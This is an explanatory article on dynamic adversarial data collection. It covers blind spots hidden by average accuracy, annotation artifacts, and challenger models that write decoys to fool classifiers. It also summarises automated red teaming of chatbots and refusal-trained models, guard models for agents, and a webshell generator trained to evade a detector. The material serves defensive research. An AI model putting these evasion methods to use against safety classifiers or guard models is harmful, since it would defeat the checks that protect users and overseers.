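# Dynamic adversarial data collection: how challenger models find a classifier's blind spots

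## Why a classifier with a high test score can still have blind spots

Dynamic adversarial data collection gathers training examples for a classifier by looking for its mistakes. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a message harmful or harmless, or a handwritten digit as one of the ten numerals. A challenger, which can be a person or another model, produces decoys, which are examples that belong to one class but that the current classifier assigns to another. Once someone has checked the labels, the developers retrain the classifier on the decoys, and the challenger starts again on the new version. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and concern language. They grew out of a common frustration that models scored very high on standard tests but still failed on simple inputs that the tests hardly contained.

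### What an average hides

Every possible input can be represented as a point in a space, with similar inputs close together. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the points the classifier puts in different classes. Training shifts this surface until most of the training examples lie on the correct side. Where training examples are scarce, they do little to constrain the surface, so a whole group of similar inputs can end up on the wrong side.

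A classifier that looks for harmful messages can flag a harmless message, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, doesn't distinguish between these errors. It also averages over the kinds of input that the classifier handles well and the kinds it handles badly.

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of the 1,000 messages in a test set correctly, for an accuracy of 95 percent. Suppose also that 60 of the messages are threats in polite language, and that 48 of the 50 errors fall among them. The classifier is then right on 20 percent of the polite threats and 99.8 percent of the other messages. Polite threats are a blind spot, meaning a kind of input on which the classifier errs far more often than its overall score suggests. A developer who looks only at the overall score cannot tell this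 classifier from one whose errors are spread evenly across all kinds of message. If polite threats made up 1 percent of the test set, a classifier could miss every one of them and still score 99 percent. A kind of message that is rare in the test set may still be common in use, because someone who wants to get a threat past the filter will try phrasings until one works and then keep using it.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) documents real blind spots in two models. The first found 98.1 percent of hip fractures in a set of X-rays, but only 90 percent of those a radiologist had marked as subtle, which made up 6 percent of the total. The second detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUC of 0.87 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative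 one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 for patients without one. The model had partly learned to spot patients whom a doctor had already treated, and it was weakest on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. Treated patients made up 80 percent of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, which raised the overall AUC.

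Accuracy on the training data may not reveal a blind spot either. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy on test photographs averaged 94.8 percent, but was only 41.1 percent on the worst of four groups defined by hair color and gender. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. On the training photographs, the model was at least 99.9 percent accurate in every group. Sagawa and colleagues then trained a model to minimize its loss on the worst group rather than on average, and stopped the training early. This raised accuracy on the worst group to 88.3 percent and lowered average accuracy by about three points. The method works only if somebody can name the groups beforehand, so the case for a challenger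 is strongest when nobody can.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes two causes of poor performance on a group. One is rarity. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it can neglect a rare group with little effect on the average. The other is inherent difficulty. Some groups closely resemble members of another class, which limits how low any model's error can go. More examples should help with rarity, but they cannot reduce error below that limit. Reporting scores by group would at least make both problems visible, but according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), standard leaderboards still rarely do so.

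### Accidental cues in the data

In the examples so far, the test set includes the group the classifier handles poorly, but the average score hides it. A test set can also be misleading as a whole if it shares an accidental pattern with the training data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named these patterns annotation artifacts. They are traces of how people wrote the examples, and a model can use them to guess the label without doing the task.

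Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They took shortcuts. To write a contradiction, they often added "not" or "nobody", or said that everyone was asleep. To write a hypothesis that follows, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dogs" with "animals". Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the task should have been impossible, but the classifier got 67 percent of the test set right. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34 percent.

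They then divided the test set into examples that the classifier shown only half of each example got right ("Easy") and examples it got wrong ("Hard"). The best of three strong models of the day scored 86.5 percent on the full set, 93.4 on the Easy part and 72.7 on the Hard part. So the overall score depended considerably on how well the cues worked. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because both sets come from the same workers with the same habits. A model that relies on a cue will have a blind spot wherever the cue points the wrong way, as when a hypothesis contains "not" but does follow from its premise.

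Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the SNLI instructions and collected their hypotheses without filtering. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86 to 96 percent accuracy on the machine-written sets, compared with 72 percent on the human-written set. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions.

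Some tests have stronger artifacts than others. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only model on some of a visual test's questions, then had it answer the rest without the pictures. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in which "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions, but made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge. In fact checking, *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites work in which models that read only the claim are competitive with models that also read the evidence.

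Security classifiers have the same problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts (attempts to misuse or hijack a language model) on 18 public datasets. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on the usual test, which uses unseen prompts from the same datasets, but only 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a detector can do well on the usual test by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6 percent of the time.

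Deleting the easy examples can backfire, as Gururangan and colleagues explained. If every contradiction containing the word "no" is removed, the remaining examples with that word all carry the other two labels, so "no" becomes a cue against contradiction. The problem is the mix of examples, even when no single example is wrong. Gururangan and colleagues suggested, among other things, using a model during collection to flag examples that rely on overused patterns while people are still writing. Static collection can't provide that feedback, because the data is gathered once and the writers see no model.

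### The loop in five steps

Hugging Face's *How to train your model dynamically using adversarial data* (2022), a tutorial from a company that hosts machine-learning models, demonstrates dynamic adversarial data collection on a small scale. Its classifier identifies handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images and labels 89 percent of the standard test set correctly. Visitors to a web page draw digits and see the classifier's predictions. The tutorial encourages them to try odd handwriting and to draw digits against the edge of the canvas. The program saves the drawings that fool the classifier, retrains it once enough have accumulated, and puts the new version on the page. One pass through these steps is called a round. Larger projects follow the same steps but usually also check the labels, which the tutorial does not do.

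1. Produce. The challenger writes candidates. The developers decide who or what the challenger is, whether it sees the classifier's verdict while it works, and whether it starts from a blank page or alters a real example.
2. Select. The simplest rule keeps whatever the classifier gets wrong. Other rules also keep near misses, or pick candidates so that the kept set resembles the target distribution, the mix of inputs on which the classifier has to work. A set consisting purely of errors can be a very strange sample of the world.
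3. Check labels. If a visitor draws a 7 that everyone else would read as a 1, the classifier's "1" is hardly a mistake, and training on the drawing as a 7 would do harm. The project has to settle who checks, how many checkers must agree, and what happens to disputed cases.
4. Retrain. The open choices are how much old data to mix with the new and whether to train from scratch or continue from the existing classifier.
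5. Repeat. The challenger now faces the retrained classifier, and perhaps its predecessors too. Somebody has to decide when to stop. Early projects ran three or four rounds; Eric Wallace and colleagues later ran twenty.

### From contests to machine challengers

The format came from Build It Break It Fix It, a computer security contest in which teams wrote programs and attacked one another's. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) adapted it to language in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. They objected that researchers trained and tested systems on samples from the same source, so a system could ignore negation, for example, and lose very little accuracy, because negation is fairly infrequent. In their contest, "builders" supplied systems for tasks such as judging whether a film review was favorable, and "breakers" took real sentences and changed them slightly. A pair of sentences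 broke a system if it got one right and the other wrong. A breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping the system would read "mad" as angry. Two of the four teams attacking the review systems already generated their sentences by machine, with people screening the output. The contest ended with the scoring, and the rules did not include retraining the systems.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. They retrained the classifier on 1,000 of these messages, then ran two more rounds in which a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. The workers earned game points with no cash value. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid a bonus for each example confirmed to have fooled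 the model, and Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, moved the procedure to a public website. The preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection*, held in July 2022, still described the data as human-written, but it also allowed for people cooperating with a model instead of trying to defeat it.

Human challengers are expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking one example at about a dollar for Adversarial NLI, against roughly fifty cents for SNLI, and they expected it to rise as classifiers became harder to fool. Recent projects use machines instead. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs without people. A language model writes candidate examples, a filter keeps the ones the classifier gets wrong, and three other models must all agree with the intended label before an example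 can enter training. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) applies ten machine-run rounds to a guard model, a classifier that vets the actions of AI agents. The challenger attempts 500 scenarios a round, and the guard's next training set draws on both the attacks it missed (false negatives) and the harmless actions it blocked (false positives).

The terminology is not standardized. The challenger is variously called a breaker, an annotator, a writer, an attacker or an adversary, and Nie and colleagues use "adversary" both for the human writer and for the model the writer is trying to fool. Kiela and colleagues call decoys "model-fooling examples". In multiple-choice tests, a tempting wrong answer is called a "distractor". "Hard negative" is a narrower term for an example outside the class being detected that the classifier wrongly accepts or nearly accepts. *AgentPolicyForge* uses "hard benign cases"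 for harmless actions that the guard blocked. Blind spots also have other names, such as "error slice" in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026).

The most common term for a decoy, "adversarial example", is also the most confusing, because it has an older use for inputs with tiny computed changes. In those attacks, an algorithm alters a few pixels or characters of an existing input until the classifier's answer changes, ideally so slightly that a person would notice no difference. A challenger usually writes something new or changes an example enough that a reader sees the change. The distinction matters more for text than for images because, as Dinan and colleagues point out, even a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning and therefore its correct label.

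Active learning, like dynamic adversarial data collection, aims to focus effort on informative examples. It selects items for people to label from an existing pool of unlabeled data, often those on which the model is least certain. It can therefore find only what the pool contains, and it tends to miss inputs on which the model is confidently wrong. Generative adversarial networks also set two models against each other. A generator makes, say, images of faces, and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Developers usually keep the generator and discard the second network after training, whereas in dynamic adversarial data collection they keep the classifier and use the challenger's output as training data.

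## How a challenger model writes candidate decoys

The loop begins when a challenger model writes candidate inputs. The mix it produces before any selection is its proposal distribution. This mix limits the later steps, which can discard candidates but cannot add kinds that the challenger never writes. The challenger can write without any information about the classifier, or its output can depend to varying degrees on the classifier's verdicts. More guidance from the verdicts usually raises the fooling rate, which is the share of the challenger's valid examples that the classifier gets wrong, but it can also make the examples more alike.

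### Plain oversampling

The simplest challenger is an ordinary language model that writes far more examples than the developers need. The developers then run the classifier on these examples and keep the ones it gets wrong. The SWAG dataset of 2018, covered in the next section, began with a similar surplus of machine-written examples.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how often plain sampling produces a hit. Their target was a chatbot, so a hit was a question that drew an offensive reply, but candidates can be produced the same way for a classifier. They had Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, continue the line "List of questions to ask someone: 1." Of half a million distinct questions, 3.7 percent were hits. That is one hit for every 27 candidates, which is practical when sampling takes little compute. If retraining cut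 the rate to 0.1 percent, each hit would take a thousand candidates.

Adding earlier hits to the prompt is an easy way to improve the results. Perez and colleagues put five of the model's own earlier questions in each prompt, sampling them with probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the estimated probability that the reply to the question was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 55 times as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0.5. This raised the hit rate, and the new questions were about as varied as before.

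Unguided edits to existing text, such as typos and synonyms, have become a weak source of decoys. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that these edits fooled GPT-4o and Llama 3, used as classifiers, about 0 to 1 percent of the time. Rewriting guided by the classifier's verdicts succeeded in 25 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task.

### Learning from human decoys, and helping people write more

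A generator can also learn from decoys that people have written. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to question answering, where a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. The loop works the same way, even though such a model doesn't choose from a fixed set of classes. The researchers started from AdversarialQA, a collection of questions that crowdworkers had written to defeat three earlier models.

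One pipeline takes a passage from Wikipedia, picks out phrases that could be answers, and has a generator write a question for each phrase. The generator trains on the adversarial questions in AdversarialQA and 10,000 ordinary questions. In a hand check of 30 questions per version, 28 were valid when the generator had trained on both kinds, and 23 when it had trained on the adversarial questions alone. The invalid questions usually had a correct answer other than the intended phrase.

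To clean the output, the researchers had six question-answering models attempt every question. They kept a question if at least five of the models gave the intended answer. Otherwise, they replaced the intended answer with one that at least two models agreed on, or dropped the question if no two agreed. Discarding every question the models got "wrong" would have removed hard but valid questions along with the faulty ones.

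The resulting model, SynQA, trained first on 314,811 machine-written questions and then on the human-written ones. Crowdworkers were randomly assigned to different models and earned a bonus for each confirmed success in fooling them. They fooled SynQA 8.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.6 percent for a model trained only on the human-written questions. The rate was 12.3 percent for a version trained on 1.5 million more machine-written questions, based on other Wikipedia passages, so adding synthetic data did not always help.

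The same researchers saw that without human writers, the examples could be no more varied than the generator's output. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) therefore used a similar generator to assist human writers. A crowdworker read a passage and highlighted an answer, and the assistant suggested a question. The worker could accept the suggestion, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. The workers attacked a stronger model that had been trained on SynQA's data.

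The order of the assistant's suggestions made a large difference. The assistant could begin with the questions the generator rated most likely, those the target model answered worst, or those the target model was least confident about. In some settings the assistant also proposed the answer, so the worker only had to check and adjust. The table gives results for an assistant trained on AdversarialQA. Times per question are medians, and other workers checked every example.

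| Setting | Time per question | Fooling rate | Time per confirmed fooling question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target model, no assistant | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 192 min |
| Target model, no assistant | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 81 min |
| Suggested questions, likeliest first | 54.2 s | 3.09% | 41 min |
| Suggested questions, hardest first | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 21 min |
| Suggested questions and answers, likeliest first | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 16 min |
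| Suggested questions and answers, hardest first | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 11 min |

The best setting cut the time per fooling question by a factor of about seven. Hard suggestions on their own slowed the writers slightly, presumably because they needed more repair, but the resulting questions fooled the model often enough that the time per fooling question still fell. The likeliest suggestions, combined with proposed answers, saved the most time per question, 37.4 percent. In ordinary collection, where writers had no target model to beat, an assistant trained on ordinary questions saved 34.4 percent of the time, but the fooling rate stayed at about 0.6 percent.

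A high fooling rate did not guarantee the best training data either. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new model on 2,000 questions from each setting and tested it on the AdversarialQA questions written to defeat BERT, a widely used language model. The score, which measures word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, was 34.2 for unaided adversarial writing, 36.2 for the setting with a 9.46 percent fooling rate, and 40.3 for the setting with a 5.63 percent rate. The training sets were small, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

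### Steering each word with the classifier's score

In all these methods, the classifier judges an example only after it is complete, if at all. In *TOXIGEN*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the classifier's judgment while an example was still being written. ToxiGen is a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, nearly all free of slurs and swearwords. For each new statement, the researchers showed the language model GPT-3 five example sentences about one group, either all hateful or all harmless, and had it add another of the same sort. They generated most of the dataset by plain sampling from such prompts, and a smaller part with a method they named ALICE.

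A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. ALICE combines this with the classifier's output and scores each candidate as follows:

score = λ_L log p_LM + λ_C log p_CLF

Here p_LM is the language model's probability for the token, and p_CLF is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class after the token is added to the sentence so far. The weights λ_L and λ_C set how much each probability counts, and both were 0.5. With equal weights, ranking tokens by this score is the same as ranking them by the product of the two probabilities.

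Suppose a classifier sorts restaurant reviews into favorable and unfavorable, and the challenger is writing an unfavorable review that should pass as favorable. The sentence so far is "The waiter was". The language model gives "slow" a probability of 0.6 and "unhurried" 0.3. The classifier's probability for "favorable" would be 0.2 with "slow" and 0.9 with "unhurried". With equal weights on the two log probabilities, "slow" scores −1.06 and "unhurried" scores −0.65, so the challenger chooses "unhurried". With weights of 0.7 for the language model and 0.3 for the classifier, it would choose "slow". Including the language model's probability in the score keeps the sentence fluent, since the classifier might give a high score to gibberish.

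ALICE uses beam search with a beam size of 10. It keeps the ten best partial sentences, extends each of them, and again keeps the best ten. A word with a middling score can therefore survive if later words make up for it. GPT-3's interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely next tokens, so the classifier couldn't promote a token outside that list.

To find false negatives, the researchers prompted GPT-3 with hateful examples and steered its output toward the classifier's "harmless" class. To find false positives, they prompted it with harmless examples and steered its output toward "hateful". In both cases, the prompt is supposed to fix the text's real meaning while the classifier's score changes the wording.

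ALICE generated 14,174 of ToxiGen's 274,186 statements, about 5 percent. Hartvigsen and colleagues compared it with plain sampling by generating one statement with each method from each of 125 prompts. The ALICE statements fooled HateBERT, the classifier used to steer them, 26.4 percent of the time, against 16.8 percent for the others. In a larger sample of nearly 9,000 statements labeled by people, 59.0 percent of the hateful ALICE statements fooled HateBERT, compared with 26.9 percent of the hateful statements from plain sampling. The rates for harmless statements were much closer, at 15.5 and 11.4 percent, so steering was mainly useful for finding hate that the classifier missed.

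The steering sometimes changed the meaning of a statement as well as its wording. In the comparison with matched prompts, readers judged 40.3 percent of the steered statements from hateful prompts to be hateful, against 67.7 percent of the ordinary ones. The larger sample, which did not match the prompts, showed the reverse, with 66.9 percent for steered statements and 57.9 percent for ordinary ones. In both samples, a large share of the statements did not have the label their prompt was meant to produce.

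Further training on ToxiGen raised HateBERT's AUC on three human-written datasets by 7 to 19 points, with the largest gain from 0.47 to 0.66. A second classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, gained 5 to 9 points. These gains came from training on steered and ordinary statements together. When Hartvigsen and colleagues trained HateBERT on equally large sets of one kind, the AUC was 0.66 with steered statements and 0.65 with ordinary ones on the first dataset, 0.60 and 0.61 on the second, and 0.54 and 0.59 on the third. The results are therefore good evidence that machine-written training data helps, but they only weakly suggest that steering made it better.

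### Training the challenger on what gets through

Steering leaves the language model unchanged, so the search starts over with each sentence. The alternative is to train the challenger on its past results, so that successful kinds of output become more likely. *ShellForge* (Ding, 2026) applies this to webshells, malicious scripts that intruders leave on a web server to control it later. A generator writes candidate scripts and a detector classifies them.

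After every round, scripts that the detector misses become preferred examples for the generator's next update, and scripts that it catches become rejected ones. The missed scripts also enter the detector's training set as hard positives, which are harmful examples that the detector fails to flag. A separate language model then rewrites each missed script into a harmless one that looks much the same, and another model checks that the harm is gone. These harmless versions enter the training set as hard negatives. Without them, the detector could learn to flag anything that looks unusual.

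Over six rounds, the detector's F1 score on the hard scripts rose from 0.681 to 0.981. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of malicious scripts that the detector catches.) Before any rounds, the same design had scored 0.993 on the ordinary test set, so the weakness barely showed there. Most of the detectors that Ding trained only on the original data classified about 55 percent of the hard scripts correctly, barely better than guessing. Retraining on the exchanged examples raised three rival detectors to between 91 and 95 percent, so the decoys helped detectors with quite different designs. However, all the hard scripts came from one generator, and a different challenger might still find gaps.

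A detector trained without the harmless variants raised false alarms on 86.24 percent of harmless look-alikes, while one trained with them did so on 2.02 percent. Adding the variants also lowered F1 on the ordinary test from 0.993 to 0.981. Ding describes the look-alikes as held out from training, but there are 1,090 of them, exactly as many as in the whole pool of variants that the loop produced. If the two sets overlap, the 2.02 percent figure understates the false-alarm rate on look-alikes the detector has not seen.

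The updates can also alternate much more often than once a round. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) describes training a detector of machine-written text against a rewriter, with both models updated in every training step. Each new rewrite joins a pool from which the rewriter draws examples for later rewrites, so the decoys get harder as training continues.

### Why reward-trained challengers settle on one trick

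Many challengers are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable if they earned a reward. Perez and colleagues rewarded questions according to how offensive the chatbot's reply was. The share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose from 3.7 percent with plain sampling to over 40 percent. But the generator now mostly repeated one successful type of question, and 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

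This follows from the usual objective, described in *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), of maximizing the expected reward of a generated prompt. Suppose three decoys succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A challenger that writes them equally often has an expected success rate of 0.8, while one that always writes the first has a rate of 0.9, the maximum. A developer who wants to find three blind spots would much prefer the challenger that writes all three, but the objective includes no reward for covering the other two.

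In two experiments, Chris Tava of Microsoft tracked this narrowing as it happened (*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, 2026). The targets were language models that should refuse harmful requests, but the challenger was trained in the same general way. Tava measured variety by converting each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between outputs for the same task. In three runs, this average fell by 37 to 39 percent, while the share of tasks on which the challenger's first attempt succeeded rose from almost none to between 58 and 85 percent. The outputs also grew longer, which lowers the measured distance, so Tava compared outputs of similar length and found a smaller fall of 28 to 32 percent.

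In these experiments the challenger wrote 16 outputs per task, and each earned a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training signal for an output was its reward minus the average for the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Novelty did not affect this signal, so a failed attempt at something new counted the same as a failed attempt at something stale, and a tenth copy of a successful idea counted as much as the first.

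Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for where in the loop the narrowing began. Outputs that resembled earlier successes did better than other outputs by 10 to 15 percentage points, which favored copying. By the last few of 24 iterations, one four-word opening accounted for 83 to 88 percent of the challenger's outputs. Retraining the target, which should make old tricks stop working, delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. After 12 iterations the challenger had lost half of its spread against a fixed target and a tenth against a target that kept training, but after 24 iterations it had lost nearly half in both cases. Each condition had a single run, and the target's updates were small, so more thorough retraining might do better.

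### What diversity rewards can do

Perez and colleagues' remedy was to penalize the generator for moving its word probabilities away from their starting values, as measured by KL divergence. The training objective weighted this penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α. The "invisible" questions came from the version with α = 0.3. With α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as a set that paid human writers had produced against a chatbot. The penalty keeps the generator near its starting point but doesn't encourage it to explore new kinds of questions.

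A diversity reward does so directly, by giving credit to outputs that differ from others. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding such a reward slightly lowered the success rate on the kinds of task used in training, but raised it on other kinds and made the successful outputs more varied. That tradeoff is worthwhile for finding blind spots. With some other settings, adding the reward made training fail altogether, and the researchers could not explain why. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that their challenger's outputs became less varied when it trained alongside its target, and two recent techniques for countering this kind of collapse did not solve the problem.

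Another approach, used by *Stable-GFlowNet* and related methods, replaces the objective and trains the challenger to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. In the example with three decoys, the challenger would write them 37.5, 33.3 and 29.2 percent of the time. The expected success rate would be 0.81 instead of 0.9, but the challenger would keep using all three.

Proportional sampling can still settle in one region if the challenger never finds the others. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that plain reward training collapsed badly, and that both a novelty reward and proportional sampling produced differently worded outputs that all fell into a single category of harm. Its proposed method adapts the target during training so that the challenger moves from easy weaknesses to harder ones, and it reached 6 of 11 categories. This looks more hopeful than Tava's result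 with a retrained target, though the two used different training methods and measures of variety.

The choice of measure matters for the reward too. In Tava's second experiment, a count of shared three-word sequences showed no comparable decline, because outputs for the same task shared few such sequences even at the start. A challenger rewarded for novel wording could therefore earn the full reward while repeating one idea. A measure based on categories comes closer to what a developer cares about, but someone has to define the categories first, and a blind spot may lie outside all of them.

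It also helps to use more than one challenger. Perez and colleagues compared plain sampling, prompting with earlier hits, reward training and human writers. Each balanced variety and hit rate differently, and none was best for both. Of the human writers' questions, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent from plain sampling and at most 19 percent from reward training. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and machines find different failures.

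## How adversarial filtering picks the decoys a classifier gets wrong

Adversarial filtering trains one model after another and, each time, replaces decoys that the latest model classifies easily with harder ones. If developers instead kept the candidates that a single trained classifier gets wrong, those decoys would only be sure to fool that classifier. A fresh copy of the same model, trained on half of them, might learn what they have in common and get the other half right.

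*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a multiple-choice test of common sense with about 113,000 questions. Each question gives a caption from a video and the first words of the next caption, and a model must choose one of four endings. For example, after a woman on a stage sits down at a piano, she will probably put her fingers on the keys. The right ending usually comes from the video's real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier for this task scores all four endings and picks the highest, so a decoy is a wrong ending that scores above the right one.

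### One iteration by hand

The language model generated 1,023 different endings for each context. Zellers and colleagues trained five copies of it on different parts of the captions, so that no copy had been trained on the true endings of the contexts it was completing. They avoided beam search because it favors likely phrasings, which would have made the generated endings easy to recognize.

At any moment, nine of the 1,023 endings are attached to the context and the rest wait in reserve. Each iteration then runs as follows:

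1. Split the contexts at random, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing.
2. Train a model on the training part to tell true endings from the attached wrong ones.
3. For each context in the test part, find the easy endings, which are the attached wrong endings that the model scores below the true one.
4. Replace two of the easy endings with endings from the reserve that the model scores higher than the ones they replace.
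5. Return to step 1, and stop when the model's accuracy on the test part no longer falls.

If A_i is the set of wrong endings attached to context i, and f is the model's score, the easy set is

easy_i = { j in A_i : f(true ending of i) > f(wrong ending j) }

Suppose the context is "A man cracks two eggs into a bowl. He", and the challenger has written only five candidates, with three attached and two in reserve. A model trained on other contexts gives these scores:

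| Ending | Score | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| beats them with a fork (true) | 0.70 | attached | attached |
| A: bowls the bowl into a bowl | 0.20 | attached | reserve |
| B: puts the eggs on his shoes | 0.45 | attached | reserve |
| C: folds the bowl in half | 0.60 | attached | attached |
| D: pours the eggs into the toaster | 0.75 | reserve | attached |
| E: eats the fork and a lid of | 0.30 | reserve | attached |

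Before the swap, the true ending has the highest score of the four attached endings, so the model answers correctly. A, B and C all score below 0.70, so all three are easy. In this example, the filter replaces the two lowest, A with E and B with D. Both swaps are allowed because a new ending only has to outscore the one it replaces. D scores higher than the true ending, so the same model would now get the question wrong. E is still easy, and a later iteration may remove it.

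Because the reserve is large, the filter can find endings that even a good model scores above the true one. If a model ranked the true ending above 99 percent of the 1,023 machine-written endings, about ten would still score higher, which is enough to fill all nine places.

### Why each iteration splits the data again

With a fixed split, the filter would never revise the endings in the training part, and it would fit the decoys in the test part to a model that had never trained on anything like them. When the data are split again at each iteration, a context that has just received new endings has a four in five chance of being in the next training part, where the next model sees those endings labeled as wrong. If many of the new decoys mention toasters, that model can learn that a toaster suggests a wrong ending. The toaster endings in its own test part then become easy to reject, and the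 filter replaces them. A pattern therefore survives only if models still can't use it to identify decoys after having had the chance to learn it.

Zellers and colleagues defined an adversarial dataset in these terms. Take one example out of a dataset of N examples, train the model on the others, and measure its error on the one left out. Repeat this for every example and average the results:

I(D, f) = (1/N) × Σ loss on example i of the model f trained on D without i

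A dataset D is adversarial for f if this average is high. Here f is the family of models that a given design can produce when trained on different data. No model in the family should be able to learn the task from most of the dataset and apply it to the rest, which is a stronger requirement than that one trained model gets the inputs wrong. Computing the average exactly would take N training runs per candidate dataset, and the repeated random splits are a way to raise it with less computation.

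A simpler filter involves no retraining. Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by nearly 1,000 experts, tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). At the test's release in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent. The filter made low scores at release inevitable, but it does not ensure that a model since trained on similar questions will also score low.

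Zellers and colleagues filtered SWAG with a deliberately shallow combination of four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its predictability under the language model, its words, and its pattern of common words and parts of speech. They reasoned that such features shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video, so any success based on them had to come from artifacts. The researchers left alone endings that were absurd in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose.

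Over the iterations, the four models' combined accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance. For the first 100 iterations, the filter used only the model that looked at length and predictability, to save time. The combined accuracy fell substantially only after the filter added the other three, so decoys selected to fool a narrow set of models can still be easy for a slightly wider set.

After the filtering, crowdworkers checked the endings. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question, less than half Kiela and colleagues' estimate for each SNLI example. The simple text classifier that had exposed SNLI's artifacts scored only 29 percent on SWAG, where guessing gives 25. The best model of the day reached 59.2 percent, against 88 percent for a majority vote of five crowdworkers. But a stronger model than the simple classifier, given only the endings, scored 43.6 percent. Zellers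 and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artifacts probably remained and suggested running the filter again as better models appeared.

### BERT and the style of the generator

Within months, Google's BERT reached over 86 percent on SWAG, close to the human score. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated in *HellaSwag* whether BERT had acquired common sense or had found something in the data that the style models had missed.

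BERT scored 86.7 percent when it was trained and tested on intact SWAG questions. When it was trained and tested without the context, it still scored 74.8 percent, even though nobody can say what happens next without knowing what happened before. Keeping the context but shuffling the words of every ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With the context removed and the words shuffled, BERT scored 60.4 percent, which was higher than any earlier model had scored on the intact questions.

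Some of the 74.8 percent accuracy might reflect good judgment, because a few endings are absurd whatever comes before them. Shuffling the words makes that a poor explanation for most of it, although a strange pairing such as "horse" and "hose" is still there after a shuffle. BERT passed the old record of 59 percent after only 64 training examples, but needed more than 16,000 to come near human accuracy. A model that already understood everyday events should not have needed so many, which also suggests that BERT relied on style. Zellers and colleagues concluded that it had mostly learned to tell the machine's writing from people's.

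To make the decoys harder for BERT, HellaSwag reran the filter on video captions with BERT-Large, the bigger version of the model, in place of the four style models. With endings from SWAG's original generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75 percent, however long the filter ran. When GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, replaced that generator, accuracy dropped below 30 percent with the same filter.

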